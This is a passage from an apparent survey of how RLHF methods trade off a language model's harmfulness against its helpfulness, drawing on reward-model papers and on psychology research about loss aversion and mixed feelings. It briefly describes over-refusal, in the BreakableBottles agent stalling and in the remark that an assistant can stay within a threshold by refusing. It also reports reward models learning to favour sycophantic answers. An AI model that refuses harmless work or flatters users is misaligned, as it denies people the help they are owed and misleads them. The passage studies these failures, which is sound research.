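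These figures show that the whole procedure worked on these prompts, but they can't show how much the limit contributed, because every round also added new labels and every round after the first added attacks aimed at the model's current weaknesses. No model trained with ordinary RLHF went through the same three rounds for comparison. The evaluation prompts came from the harm categories, open datasets and the researchers' attacks, so the helpfulness gain is also weak evidence about over-refusal (declining harmless requests).

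### What each comparison isolates

Safe RLHF differs from ordinary RLHF in its labels, its use of two models and its multiplier, which changes during training. Any of these differences might explain its results. Dai and colleagues ran several smaller comparisons that help separate the effects of the three.

| Comparison with Safe RLHF | What changes | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators give one overall judgment | The question put to annotators | Agreement among people |
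| Ordinary RLHF on overall judgments | Labels, models and multiplier together | GPT-4 |
| Cost model without safety labels | The source of the zero point | Accuracy on human labels |
| Safety classifier in place of the cost model | The rankings of harm | GPT-4 |
| Seven fixed harm weights | Whether the multiplier moves | GPT-4 |

The evidence for asking separate questions comes from human annotators and doesn't depend on training a policy. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall judgment. In spot checks, the researchers accepted at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. These results support asking two questions, although consistent answers aren't necessarily better ones. They don't specifically support putting a limit on the harm score.

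Training on the overall judgments with ordinary RLHF made the model clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. This is the comparison a developer choosing between the two methods would want, and it used responses from the same first round. It can't show what caused the difference, because several things changed at once.

In a narrower test, the researchers used a safety classifier's output as the harm score, and harmlessness improved much less. A classifier learns whether a response is safe or unsafe, but not which of two unsafe responses is worse. The rankings therefore seem to help in a way that the labels don't, probably because the policy can use them to improve even when all its responses are unsafe.

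The comparison with seven fixed weights comes closest to isolating the effect of the moving multiplier. Dai and colleagues kept the separate labels and both models, and trained policies on $r - \mu C$ with μ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF. This is evidence for letting the weight move, but the grid has a wide gap between 2 and 5. A stronger test would also have included a fixed weight equal to the value the multiplier settled on. If that weight had done as well, the benefit would have come from finding the right weight, not from changing it during training.

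No comparison isolates the effect of using two models instead of one. A test would train one model on both sets of labels, as Bai and colleagues did, and compare it with two models, each trained on one of those sets.

The choice of judge matters too. According to the first version of Dai and colleagues' paper, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, judged the win rates in the comparisons of trained policies. Its ratings broadly matched those of people in the main evaluation, which is some reassurance. But in the harmlessness prompt published for that evaluation, the researchers told GPT-4 that an already safe response "has to try to bring more helpful information". If they used the same prompt for the smaller comparisons, the harmlessness scores there partly measured helpfulness.

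### A larger dataset with degrees of harm

Some of the same researchers later built *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels in 19 harm categories, along with 166,800 preference records. Annotators ranked the same pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also gave one overall preference. GPT-4 suggested labels with reasons, which the annotators could accept or correct. This made the work faster but means the labels aren't purely human.

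The researchers trained three generations of Alpaca models with each kind of preference and measured how often each trained model beat its own starting point. In the second generation, Safe RLHF on separate rankings won 94.0% of comparisons on harmlessness and 87.4% on helpfulness, against 88.6% and 84.3% for ordinary RLHF on overall preferences. In the first generation, Safe RLHF was only slightly ahead on harmlessness, at 86.5% against 86.1%, but further ahead on helpfulness, at 87.3% against 81.4%. Safe RLHF did better every time, but the labels, the models and the multiplier again all changed together, so the results don't show which change helped. The dataset is public and contains both kinds of judgment, so other researchers could test these changes separately.

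Ji and colleagues also checked the learned zero point. They asked people to grade the safety of responses on a scale where 3 or lower meant unsafe, and compared the grades with the cost model's scores. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, which matches the boundary between unsafe and safe. This is better evidence than the model's accuracy at predicting the kind of yes-or-no labels it was trained on, because it suggests that the distance from zero also tracks how unsafe people find a response.

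The dataset also adds severity labels. People can deal with minor harm, such as a verbal argument, themselves. Moderate harm requires the authorities or other professionals, and severe harm, such as a terrorist attack, threatens whole groups. Safe RLHF averages all of these together, so enough harmless answers can offset a severely harmful one. Ji and colleagues used the severity labels to train a filter, which identified the level correctly 85% of the time. Developers could also use the labels to set separate limits for different levels, since a constrained Markov decision process can have any number of cost functions. They could then keep severe harm close to zero while allowing more minor harm.

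## The case for separate scores that are traded off by a rule

A harm limit creates a large jump between how responses just under it and just over it are treated, and extra limits for different levels of severity only add more jumps. The third position lets benefit offset harm at every level, but requires more benefit per unit of harm as the harm grows. A small benefit could then make up for a tactless remark, but almost no answer would be useful enough to make up for instructions for releasing toxic gas.

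### A rising price for harm

In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas developed this idea for reinforcement learning agents with several objectives. They argue that human values conflict and that nobody can say exactly how much of one is worth giving up for another, so a cautious agent should avoid doing very badly on any of them.

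They started from loss aversion and maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst score is highest. Strict maximin ignores every score but the worst, so they looked for a softer version that gives the worst score the most weight and the others some. They also wanted what they call zero-point consistency. Doing nothing has a value of 0, and a formula should keep good scores above 0 and bad scores below it, so that an agent can tell whether an action is better than doing nothing.

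Their main formula is SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It transforms each score separately and then adds the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0. \end{cases}$$

In the blocked drain example, response A had a benefit of 8 and a harm of 5, and response B had a benefit of 3 and no harm, so plain subtraction tied them at 3. Harm enters the formula as a negative number. A's benefit becomes ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and its harm becomes 1 − e⁵ ≈ −147.41, for a total of about −145. B's total is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so B ranks higher.

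A second formula, SEBA (squared error based alignment), leaves benefit unchanged and squares the harm before subtracting it. A scores 8 − 25 = −17 and B scores 3. A harm of size $h$ lowers the score by $h^2$, so the average harm weight is $h$, which is 1 for a harm of 1 and 5 for a harm of 5. To beat B, A would need a benefit above 28 under SEBA and about 4 × 10⁶⁴ under SFELLA, so SFELLA effectively rules A out.

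Loss aversion inspired both SFELLA and SEBA, but in these formulas each extra unit of harm matters more than the one before, whereas in Kahneman and Tversky's function each extra unit of loss matters a little less. Experiments on loss aversion therefore support giving harm extra weight, but not increasing that weight as harm grows. Smith and colleagues also argue from biology that an animal needs water more urgently the more dehydrated it is, which fits the increasing weight better.

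The timing of the transformation also matters. Smith and colleagues point out that an agent can transform each reward as it arrives or transform its estimate of the long-run total, and they did the latter. Suppose one response in ten has a harm of 5 and the rest have none. Squaring each harm and then averaging gives a penalty of 2.5. Averaging first gives 0.5, which squares to 0.25. Transforming the average lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, much as the average limit in Safe RLHF does.

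### Tests against a threshold

The main competing method in their experiments came from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021), a paper on getting agents to do a task without unnecessary side effects. Its thresholded lexicographic agent first compares actions by their impact on the surroundings, ignoring any improvement beyond a set threshold. Among actions that reach the threshold, it picks the one that is best for the task, without ever adding the two scores together.

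Smith and colleagues compared the methods in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of tiles. In BreakableBottles, an agent carries bottles along a corridor. It earns 25 points for each delivery and loses a point for each step. It can carry two bottles at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile. A dropped bottle breaks. A separate impact score records whether a bottle is on the floor.

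The SFELLA agent learned this task faster than the threshold agent. The two did equally well after 5,000 practice runs, so SFELLA's advantage was making fewer mistakes while learning. In some repetitions, the threshold agent stopped improving around run 2,000 and caught up only around run 4,000. Once it had picked up two bottles, it couldn't put one down, and every step towards the destination risked a breakage. It stopped trying to finish because doing nothing kept it within the threshold. A chat assistant can similarly stay within a threshold by refusing to answer.

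The other results were mixed. The threshold agent did better in Sokoban, where the agent has to move a box without pushing it into a corner. The researchers also multiplied the impact score by factors between 0.01 and 100, expecting SFELLA to perform better than the threshold agent under this change. It did better in 5 of the 16 resulting tests and worse in 2. SEBA did worse than plain addition because the impact score in these environments could rise above zero, and squaring a positive score penalises an improvement as if it were a harm.

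SFELLA uses a logarithm for benefits, so the benefit score rises more slowly as benefits increase but never stops rising. A further experiment shows why this matters. Agents had to balance food and drink and could also collect gold. When gold was very valuable, the SFELLA agent collected about 100 points of it per thousand steps and gave up about 2 points of food and drink. An agent whose formula capped the benefit score mostly ignored the gold.

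These environments are small and the researchers wrote the scores by hand, so they provide little evidence about learned reward models, whose scores contain errors. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that noisy estimates cause problems for agents that choose actions by a non-linear rule. SFELLA could be especially vulnerable to such errors, because scoring a harm of 5 as 6 raises the penalty from about 147 to about 402.

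### One network with several scores

These rules need separate scores for harm and benefit, and a multi-head reward model is one way to get them. It has a small output layer, called a head, for each score, and all the heads sit on top of one shared network. This takes less compute than training a whole network for each score, but training the heads together can make them interfere with one another.

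Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built one called ArmoRM. They froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and added 19 heads, each trained to predict one kind of rating of single responses. Such ratings show the size of the difference between responses, which preference labels do not. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, so the researchers converted them all to run from 0 to 1.

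Only one of the 19 heads concerns safety. Its training labels were 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, which gives it the zero point that comparisons lack. But the labels don't distinguish mild harm from severe harm, so a score in the middle is more likely to indicate uncertainty about whether the response is safe than to indicate moderate harm.

To combine the scores, ArmoRM uses a gate, a small network that takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each head:

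$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i(x, y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x) = 1.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from head $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight. The researchers wanted safety to count for a lot on prompts that invite unsafe answers and for little on mathematics problems. They trained the gate on ordinary preference comparisons, so its weights reflect how judges made the trade-off, and developers can inspect those weights. They found that most heads favoured long answers, so they corrected each score for length before combining the scores.

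The weights determine whether help can outweigh harm. Suppose the gate gives safety a weight of 0.6 and everything else a combined weight of 0.4. An unsafe response that is otherwise perfect scores 0.4, and a safe but useless one scores 0.6. If the weight on safety is only 0.3, the unsafe response scores 0.7 and the safe one 0.3. The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone. A question about a blocked drain looks harmless, so safety may get a low weight even if the response recommends mixing dangerous chemicals.

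On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, and a single-score model of the same size scored 83.6. On the safety questions, they scored 92.2 and 87.8. ArmoRM is a small model, but its overall score nearly matched the 89.3 of a model with 340 billion parameters. These results don't isolate the benefit of separate scores, because ArmoRM's heads and gate also learned from hundreds of thousands of additional ratings and comparisons.

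A more recent model allows a closer comparison. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, worked with assistants that handle images as well as text. They had GPT-4o rate responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also choose how much each should count for the question at hand. They then trained three reward models on the resulting dataset and tested them on pairs of responses whose scores clearly differed:

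| Design | Picked the response with the higher combined score |
|---|---|
| One score | 79.1% |
| Separate heads first, combination learned afterwards | 85.5% |
| Separate heads and combination learned together | 96.3% |

This supports learning separate scores. But the researchers computed the correct answers as weighted combinations of the two ratings, which favours a model designed to learn those ratings and combine them. Human verdicts may not be weighted combinations of such ratings.

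Wen and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF's approach, using their own reward models for both. On one benchmark, GPT-4o preferred their policy's responses to the original model's 67.9% of the time for harmlessness and 62.7% for helpfulness. For the policy trained with Safe RLHF's limit, the figures were 57.7% and 46.9%. But their policy also had extra training in spotting risks in images. Without that training, it still did better than the policy with a limit on most measures, but it did worse on harmlessness on a second benchmark (53.0% versus 61.5%).

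### Switching between two scores

Meta used a different rule for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because it expected a single model to struggle with both. The training reward was

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x, y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x, y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x, y) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

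where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta then standardised the result before training the policy on it.

On an untagged prompt, the reward is the safety score if that score is below the threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14 however helpful it is, while one with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets 0.95. The rule can even favour an unsafe response over a safe one. A perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, which is less than the first response's 0.14.

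In Meta's tests, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The safety tags on prompts were meant to catch some of the rest.

Meta's safety and helpfulness models performed similarly on its safety comparisons, where the safety model agreed with the human judges 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The helpfulness model had seen some safety data, and Meta didn't report a test against one model trained for both jobs. The case for using two models therefore rests mainly on the helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%.

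*MidPO* (2025) instead relabels comparisons with a switch. The more helpful response wins if its safety score is above zero, and otherwise the less helpful one wins. This works well when the less helpful response is a refusal, but if both responses are unsafe, the rule can pick the more dangerous one.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI adopted a product for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the safety of the response instead of guessing the user's intentions. One reward model gives the response a helpfulness score $h$ and another gives it a safety score $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

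$$r = h \times s.$$

A response that severely violates OpenAI's safety policy gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 no matter how helpful it is. A response that fully complies gets a 1, and one with a minor or borderline violation gets a score in between.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible within safety constraints, but only a safety score of 0 acts as a harm limit. Suppose response A has a helpfulness of 0.8 and response B, which is fully safe, has 0.3. If the safety model scores the toxic mixture in A as a severe violation, A's combined score is 0 and B wins. If it scores the mixture as borderline, at 0.5, A's combined score is 0.4 and A wins. A response with half the safety score of another has to be more than twice as helpful to win.

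That would be a problem if the only safe response were a bare refusal with near-zero helpfulness, since almost any partly unsafe answer would then earn a higher reward. The helpfulness score therefore also covers indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting safe alternatives, so a good refusal can earn a high reward.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with this method and one to either comply or refuse, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. On malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe, but the new model's safe responses scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a 4-point scale. The new model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

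Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained with refusal training. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. These results favor the method as a whole, but they don't show whether multiplying the scores is better than using a weighted sum or a harm limit, because the comparison was with refusal training and the new model also learned from different example answers.

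### Adding scores after bending them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, set out to make a sum behave as if the response had to be both helpful and harmless. They begin with a reference response for each quality, which marks what is good enough. For harmlessness this can be a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness they used a score that 85% of the starting model's own responses fall below. The combined reward is

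$$u(x, y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x, y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each σ term is the probability that a judge would prefer the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgments are independent, the total reflects the chance that the response is good enough in every respect.

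In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has a 99% chance on the first and 45% on the second. The raw scores add up to the same total for both responses. After the transformation, training favours the balanced response because its chance of beating the reference on both qualities is 81%, compared with about 45% for the lopsided one.

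Each logarithm has a ceiling of zero, so extra helpfulness soon adds almost nothing. If response B is the reference for both qualities in the drain example, B scores −1.39 and A about −5.01, and no increase in A's benefit could lift it above −5.007. But the formula is almost a plain sum for scores well below the reference, so a harmful reply can still beat a harmless one that is unhelpful enough. For example, a harmless reply that falls 10 points short on helpfulness scores about −10.7 and loses to A.

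Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. At every strength of KL penalty they tried, training on the transformed scores produced more responses that improved on both qualities than training on the raw sum did. Training on the raw sum usually made responses worse on one of them. This is the most direct evidence here that the choice of rule matters, although the policy was small and another model judged the responses.

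### What each rule requires

The rules differ in how far benefit can outweigh harm and in what properties the scores must have. The table assumes a choice between responses to the same prompt.

| Rule | Can a very large benefit outweigh a serious harm? | Does the zero point matter? | Do the units matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes, at a fixed rate | No | Yes |
| SEBA | Yes, at a rising rate | For harm | Yes |
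| SFELLA | Yes, but the rate can become prohibitive | For both | Yes |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | Only against a very unhelpful alternative | For both | Yes |
| Product | Not if the safety score is 0 | For both | No |
| Llama 2's switch | Only if the safety score passes the threshold | For the threshold | Yes |
| Thresholded lexicographic | Only if the harm is within the threshold | For the threshold | For the threshold |

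A weighted sum is the only one of these rules that works without a zero point. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to a constant added to every score. Under SFELLA, for example, if a developer moves the zero of the harm scale so that response A is at 0 and response B is 5 points better, the benefit A needs to match B falls from 4 × 10⁶⁴ to 23.

Changing the units has a similar effect. If a developer divides every score in the drain example by 10, SEBA gives A 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 and B 0.3, so A wins. Under SFELLA, B still wins, but A would overtake it with a benefit of about 15 on the original scale. SFELLA was designed for standardised scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, and a developer who doesn't standardise may end up with a rule that nearly bans harm or barely penalises it. The units of real reward models vary widely. *reward-lens*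 (2026) reports that the typical gap between a better and a worse response is 4 to 10 points in one single-score model and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM.

Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward and leaves the order unchanged. For weighted sums, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends standardising each score across a group of responses to the same prompt before adding them, and suggests starting with twice as much weight on safety as on helpfulness. Standardising makes the units comparable but sets zero at the group's average. If every response in the group contains a working poison recipe, the least harmful one still gets a positive safety score.

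### Whether the choice of rule matters in practice

Several experiments have found little difference between rules for combining scores. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate preference models for 12 qualities, including toxicity, factuality and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and combined their scores using seven rules, including a weighted sum, a product and the minimum score. All seven produced better policies than a single preference model, but Williams couldn't distinguish the differences among the rules from noise.

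Adjusting the weights to each prompt doesn't always help either. *SMOPD* (2026) describes training a separate teacher model for each reward and then training a student on a mixture of the teachers. Weights that changed with the input had no consistent advantage over equal weights, and the overall safety scores differed by at most 0.02. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a weighted sum with terms for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness, and equal weights for the three worked best.

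The two studies measured different things, which may explain why Williams's result seems to conflict with the gains from the log-sigmoid sum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues looked for responses that did well on both qualities. Williams asked which of two responses was better overall, on prompts where most answers probably involve no serious harm. The rules disagree most when a response is both very useful and very dangerous, and those cases would barely affect an average over ordinary prompts.

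Williams also gives an example of a benefit that separate scores can offer under any rule. When he fitted the weights of the sum to human preferences, the model that scored responses for avoiding sycophancy got a negative weight, because the responses people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. A single reward model would have learned to reward flattery without anyone noticing. With separate scores, a developer can see the negative weight and set it to zero without collecting new labels, although the sum then predicts people's choices slightly less well.

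## How people weigh harms against benefits

Every rule for combining harm and benefit requires a developer to decide how much harm should count, and developers can look to how people weigh the two for guidance. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and their findings point towards different designs. If people simply give a loss more weight than an equal gain, a single scale that is steeper for losses than for gains can represent their judgments. If they judge what is good about a thing separately from what is bad about it, developers have a reason to ask about harm and benefit separately. If people refuse to accept certain harms whatever they get in return, a limit on harm matches their judgments better than a weight does.

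### Whether bad is stronger than good

The broadest claim comes from a 2001 review of research on emotions, relationships, learning, memory and health by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues. They concluded that "bad is stronger than good", meaning that a bad event has larger or longer-lasting effects on people than an equally good one. They looked for an area of life where good was stronger and reported finding none. In the same year Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman made a similar case, calling the effect negativity bias. They added that people respond to bad things in more varied ways than to good things, and have more words for negative emotions than for positive ones.

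In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that psychologists should reject the claim that bad is stronger than good, because in its general form no result could count against it. Part of the problem is that Baumeister and colleagues use "stronger" for many things, including effects that last longer, events that people remember better, and whatever best predicts how long a marriage will last, and these measures can conflict. They even count both slower and faster processing of bad information as evidence of its strength.

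"Good" and "bad" are just as loosely defined. Detailed criticism of a draft is unpleasant to read but useful to have, so it could count as either. The comparison also requires a good event and a bad event of the same size. If an insult affects people more than a compliment does, a researcher can't tell without an independent measure of size whether bad things are stronger or whether this insult was worse than the compliment was good.

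Corns offers other explanations for many of the findings. An insult from a partner may make a bigger impression than a hug because people expect hugs but not insults. People may also learn more about somebody's character from discovering that they lie than from discovering that they are kind. Similarly, when a judge compares two responses from a chat assistant, one dangerous instruction may make a response lose because it leads the judge to doubt everything else in it, even if the judge gives harm no special weight.

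The best reply to Corns is to give up the universal law and defend narrower claims, in which researchers fix in advance what counts as good, bad and stronger. Corns accepts that some of these may be true and lists several worth testing, such as the claim that people remember events they judge negative better than events they judge positive. Designers of a reward model then need to know which narrow claims hold for judgments like the ones it learns from.

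### How much more a loss counts than a gain

The evidence for loss aversion comes closer to meeting Corns's standard than most of the evidence for negativity bias. The outcomes are usually sums of money, so a loss of $10 and a gain of $10 are the same size, and researchers can estimate λ from the gambles that people accept and refuse.

Tversky and Kahneman got the best-known estimate of loss aversion, 2.25, from 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who chose between gambles with no real money at stake (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*). They reported only the median, with no measure of how much the students differed. Researchers in finance still use the number in their simulations.

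The published version of this analysis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), pools 607 estimates from 150 articles. It puts the average λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The statistical model gives less weight to imprecise estimates and accounts for how estimates from the same paper tend to be similar.

That narrow interval describes the average and gives little indication of how much people vary. In 85 cases, researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of their participants. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians only 1.71, because a few people with an extreme dislike of losses raise the mean. A developer who wanted to copy human loss aversion would have to choose between matching the mean and matching the typical person, and the two values could differ by a factor of two.

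Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a much lower figure, 1.31, in a 2018 meta-analysis. They fitted the same formula to the raw choices from all the experiments instead of pooling published values. This limited them to published experiments that mixed gains with losses and whose data they could obtain, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) points out that only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion.

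The two analyses therefore differ in the experiments they cover and in the formulas behind the estimates. The formula matters more than one might expect. Some researchers let the exponent α in Kahneman and Tversky's function differ between gains and losses, and Brown and colleagues note that λ then depends on the units. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and λ is 2 when the researcher counts in dollars. If the researcher counts the same sums in cents, λ becomes

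$$2 \times 100^{0.8 - 0.9} \approx 1.26,$$

although the person's preferences haven't changed at all. Walasek and colleagues avoided this problem by using one exponent for both. Brown and colleagues included estimates of either kind, so some of the variation in their data may come from the units.

A 2014 meta-analysis of how consumers choose between brands, rather than between gambles, estimated λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. Together, the estimates suggest that people give losses some extra weight, but a λ above 2 looks too high for a typical person.

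### When loss aversion appears

The size of the loss seems to matter too. In 2020 Mrkva and colleagues reported loss aversion even for gambles with stakes of 2 to 7 euros. Zeif and Yechiam suspected that this result came from the method, one of the most popular in the field. Participants accept or reject each gamble on a list where the possible gain stays the same and the possible loss rises. Most of the losses are smaller than the gain, so a person who answers carelessly will turn down many good bets and look loss-averse. In one of Mrkva and colleagues' tasks, random answers would produce an average λ of 3.47. Some participants may also treat the list as a multiple-choice exam and accept only the gamble with the smallest loss.

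Zeif and Yechiam repeated the original lottery task and found a λ of 1.59. Putting the same gambles in random order reduced it to 1.32. They also spread the losses evenly around the gain, so that a win of $6 came with a loss of $4, $5, $6, $7 or $8. Across five studies with 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. Loss aversion was weak for losses averaging $40 (λ = 1.16) and clearer for amounts such as $100 (λ = 1.54).

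Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's curve, this result gives some support to the SFELLA and SEBA formulas of Smith and colleagues, because people gave losses no extra weight when the sums were small, and more as the stakes grew. But the weight grew only to about 1.5, far too little to justify SFELLA's penalty of 147 for a harm of 5.

All of this evidence is seriously limited as a guide to designing reward models because it comes mostly from choices about money. Of the 185 studies that Brown and colleagues counted in their 150 articles, 154 used money alone as the outcome and only two used health. Money gives gains and losses a common unit, which is what makes λ meaningful. No such unit exists for comparing the benefit of an unblocked drain with the harm of inhaling toxic gas. A developer who multiplies a learned harm score by 1.955 assumes that one point of harm is as large as one point of benefit,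 which gambling experiments cannot establish.

### Feeling good and bad about the same thing

A person offered a gamble can only accept or refuse it, so the choice combines their feelings about the gain and the loss. In the 1990s the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued that a single choice like this can hide two evaluations. According to their evaluative space model, people process a thing's good and bad aspects partly independently. The two evaluations often move in opposite directions, but either can change alone, and both can be strong at once.

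James Russell and others hold that feelings vary along one dimension from unpleasant to pleasant and a second from calm to aroused. On this view, nobody can be happy and sad at the same moment. People who report mixed feelings may be confused about what they feel, giving researchers the answer they seem to want, or switching quickly between feelings.

*Eliciting mixed emotions* (Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, 2015) pooled 63 experiments in which researchers tried to produce mixed feelings, for example with films or music. In some of them, participants held down one button whenever they felt good and another whenever they felt bad, and the researchers timed how long they held both at once. Across all 63 experiments, the average effect was a fairly large 0.77 standard deviations, and it appeared with different pairs of emotions. It was smaller when researchers asked about each emotion separately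 and used the lower of the two ratings, and larger when they asked people directly whether their feelings were mixed.

These results make it hard to dismiss mixed feelings as a measurement artifact. They don't show that opposite feelings occur at the same instant, because Berrios and colleagues accept rapid switching as one way mixed feelings arise. This hardly matters for a reward model, since a single rating can't record both reactions of a judge who alternates between admiring a response and worrying about it.

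Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, showed how a single rating can mislead. They asked 45 people, nearly all of them students, to rate robots and staplers on a nine-point scale from negative to positive. Robots averaged 5.89 and staplers 5.80, so the two looked equally neutral. The researchers then asked how positive the good aspects were, ignoring the bad ones, and how negative the bad aspects were, ignoring the good ones. From the two answers, $P$ and $N$, they calculated ambivalence as

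$$\frac{P + N}{2} - |P - N|.$$

The score is high only when both answers are high. Robots scored 4.31 and staplers 2.34. The gap was wider when the researchers asked directly about mixed feelings and indecision, with robots at 5.70 and staplers at 2.99.

In the blocked drain example, the formula gives different scores to two responses that tie under plain subtraction. Response A has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 5, so it scores 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. Response B has a benefit of 3 and no harm, so it scores 1.5 − 3 = −1.5.

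The experiment was small and compared only two objects. Telling people to ignore the good side while they rate the bad side may also encourage them to find something bad. But Stapels and Eyssel describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. People rated 29 pictures from a standard collection as neutral on a single scale, but differed widely in how conflicted the pictures made them feel.

Whether the lost information is useful depends on what is being predicted. Souders and Yu (2025), in *Beyond the bipolar*, give the example of a superb restaurant meal that arrives 45 minutes late. A customer might rate their satisfaction with the food at 9 out of 10 and their dissatisfaction with the delay at 8. They argue that the satisfaction rating would better predict whether the customer recommends the restaurant, and the dissatisfaction rating whether the customer asks for a refund. A single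 rating near the middle would predict neither well. They favour separate scales, but acknowledge that psychologists have debated the structure of feeling for more than sixty years without settling it.

### Evidence from brain scans

Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020) also looked for the two models in the brain. In *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, they analysed scans of 26 people who looked at faces, scenes and short sentences. Some items were clearly positive, some clearly negative, some neutral, and some ambiguous enough to seem both good and bad. The ambiguous items were needed to tell two scales from one, because without them positive ratings would fall as negative ratings rose.

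Mattek and colleagues analysed the same brain scans twice. In one analysis, they looked for activity that tracked a single scale from bad to good, and activity that tracked arousal. Only one small region, in the right parietal lobe, tracked the bad-to-good scale. In the other analysis, they looked for positivity and negativity separately and found several regions for each. The two analyses identified almost entirely different parts of the brain. In the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, one part tracked negativity and a neighbouring part tracked arousal, but this result is tentative because the negativity clusters there were smaller than the minimum size the researchers had set. They conclude that researchers should measure all four dimensions (the bad-to-good scale, arousal, positivity and negativity) instead of committing to either model.

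An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007) scanned 16 people as they decided whether to accept even-chance gambles with gains of $10 to $40 and losses of $5 to $20. The participants knew that three of their decisions would count for real money. Their median λ was 1.93, with individual values ranging from 0.99 to 6.75.

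Tom and colleagues found that several brain areas became more active as the possible gain rose and less active as the possible loss rose. They found no area that became more active as the possible loss grew, though there should have been one if people had a separate system for dreading losses. In the striatum, which responds to rewards, activity fell more steeply for losses than it rose for gains in 14 of the 16 people. Those with the largest difference also tended to be the most loss-averse in their choices. This looks very much like a single scale that is steeper for losses than for gains.

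Tom and colleagues warn against concluding too much when a brain scan fails to detect something, and later results are mixed. The review *The role of dopamine in risk taking* describes scans in which the striatum again combined gains and losses, but the amygdala and part of the insula responded only to losses. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, however, amygdala activity followed the overall value of the gamble.

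The two experiments may be compatible, since Mattek and colleagues' participants only looked at things while Tom and colleagues' participants had to decide. People could evaluate good and bad separately, then combine them to act. A developer who learns separate harm and benefit scores and merges them for training does much the same. But a reward model doesn't have to be organised like a brain, so this evidence is useful mainly as a clue to what judges could report if asked.

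### Blame and praise

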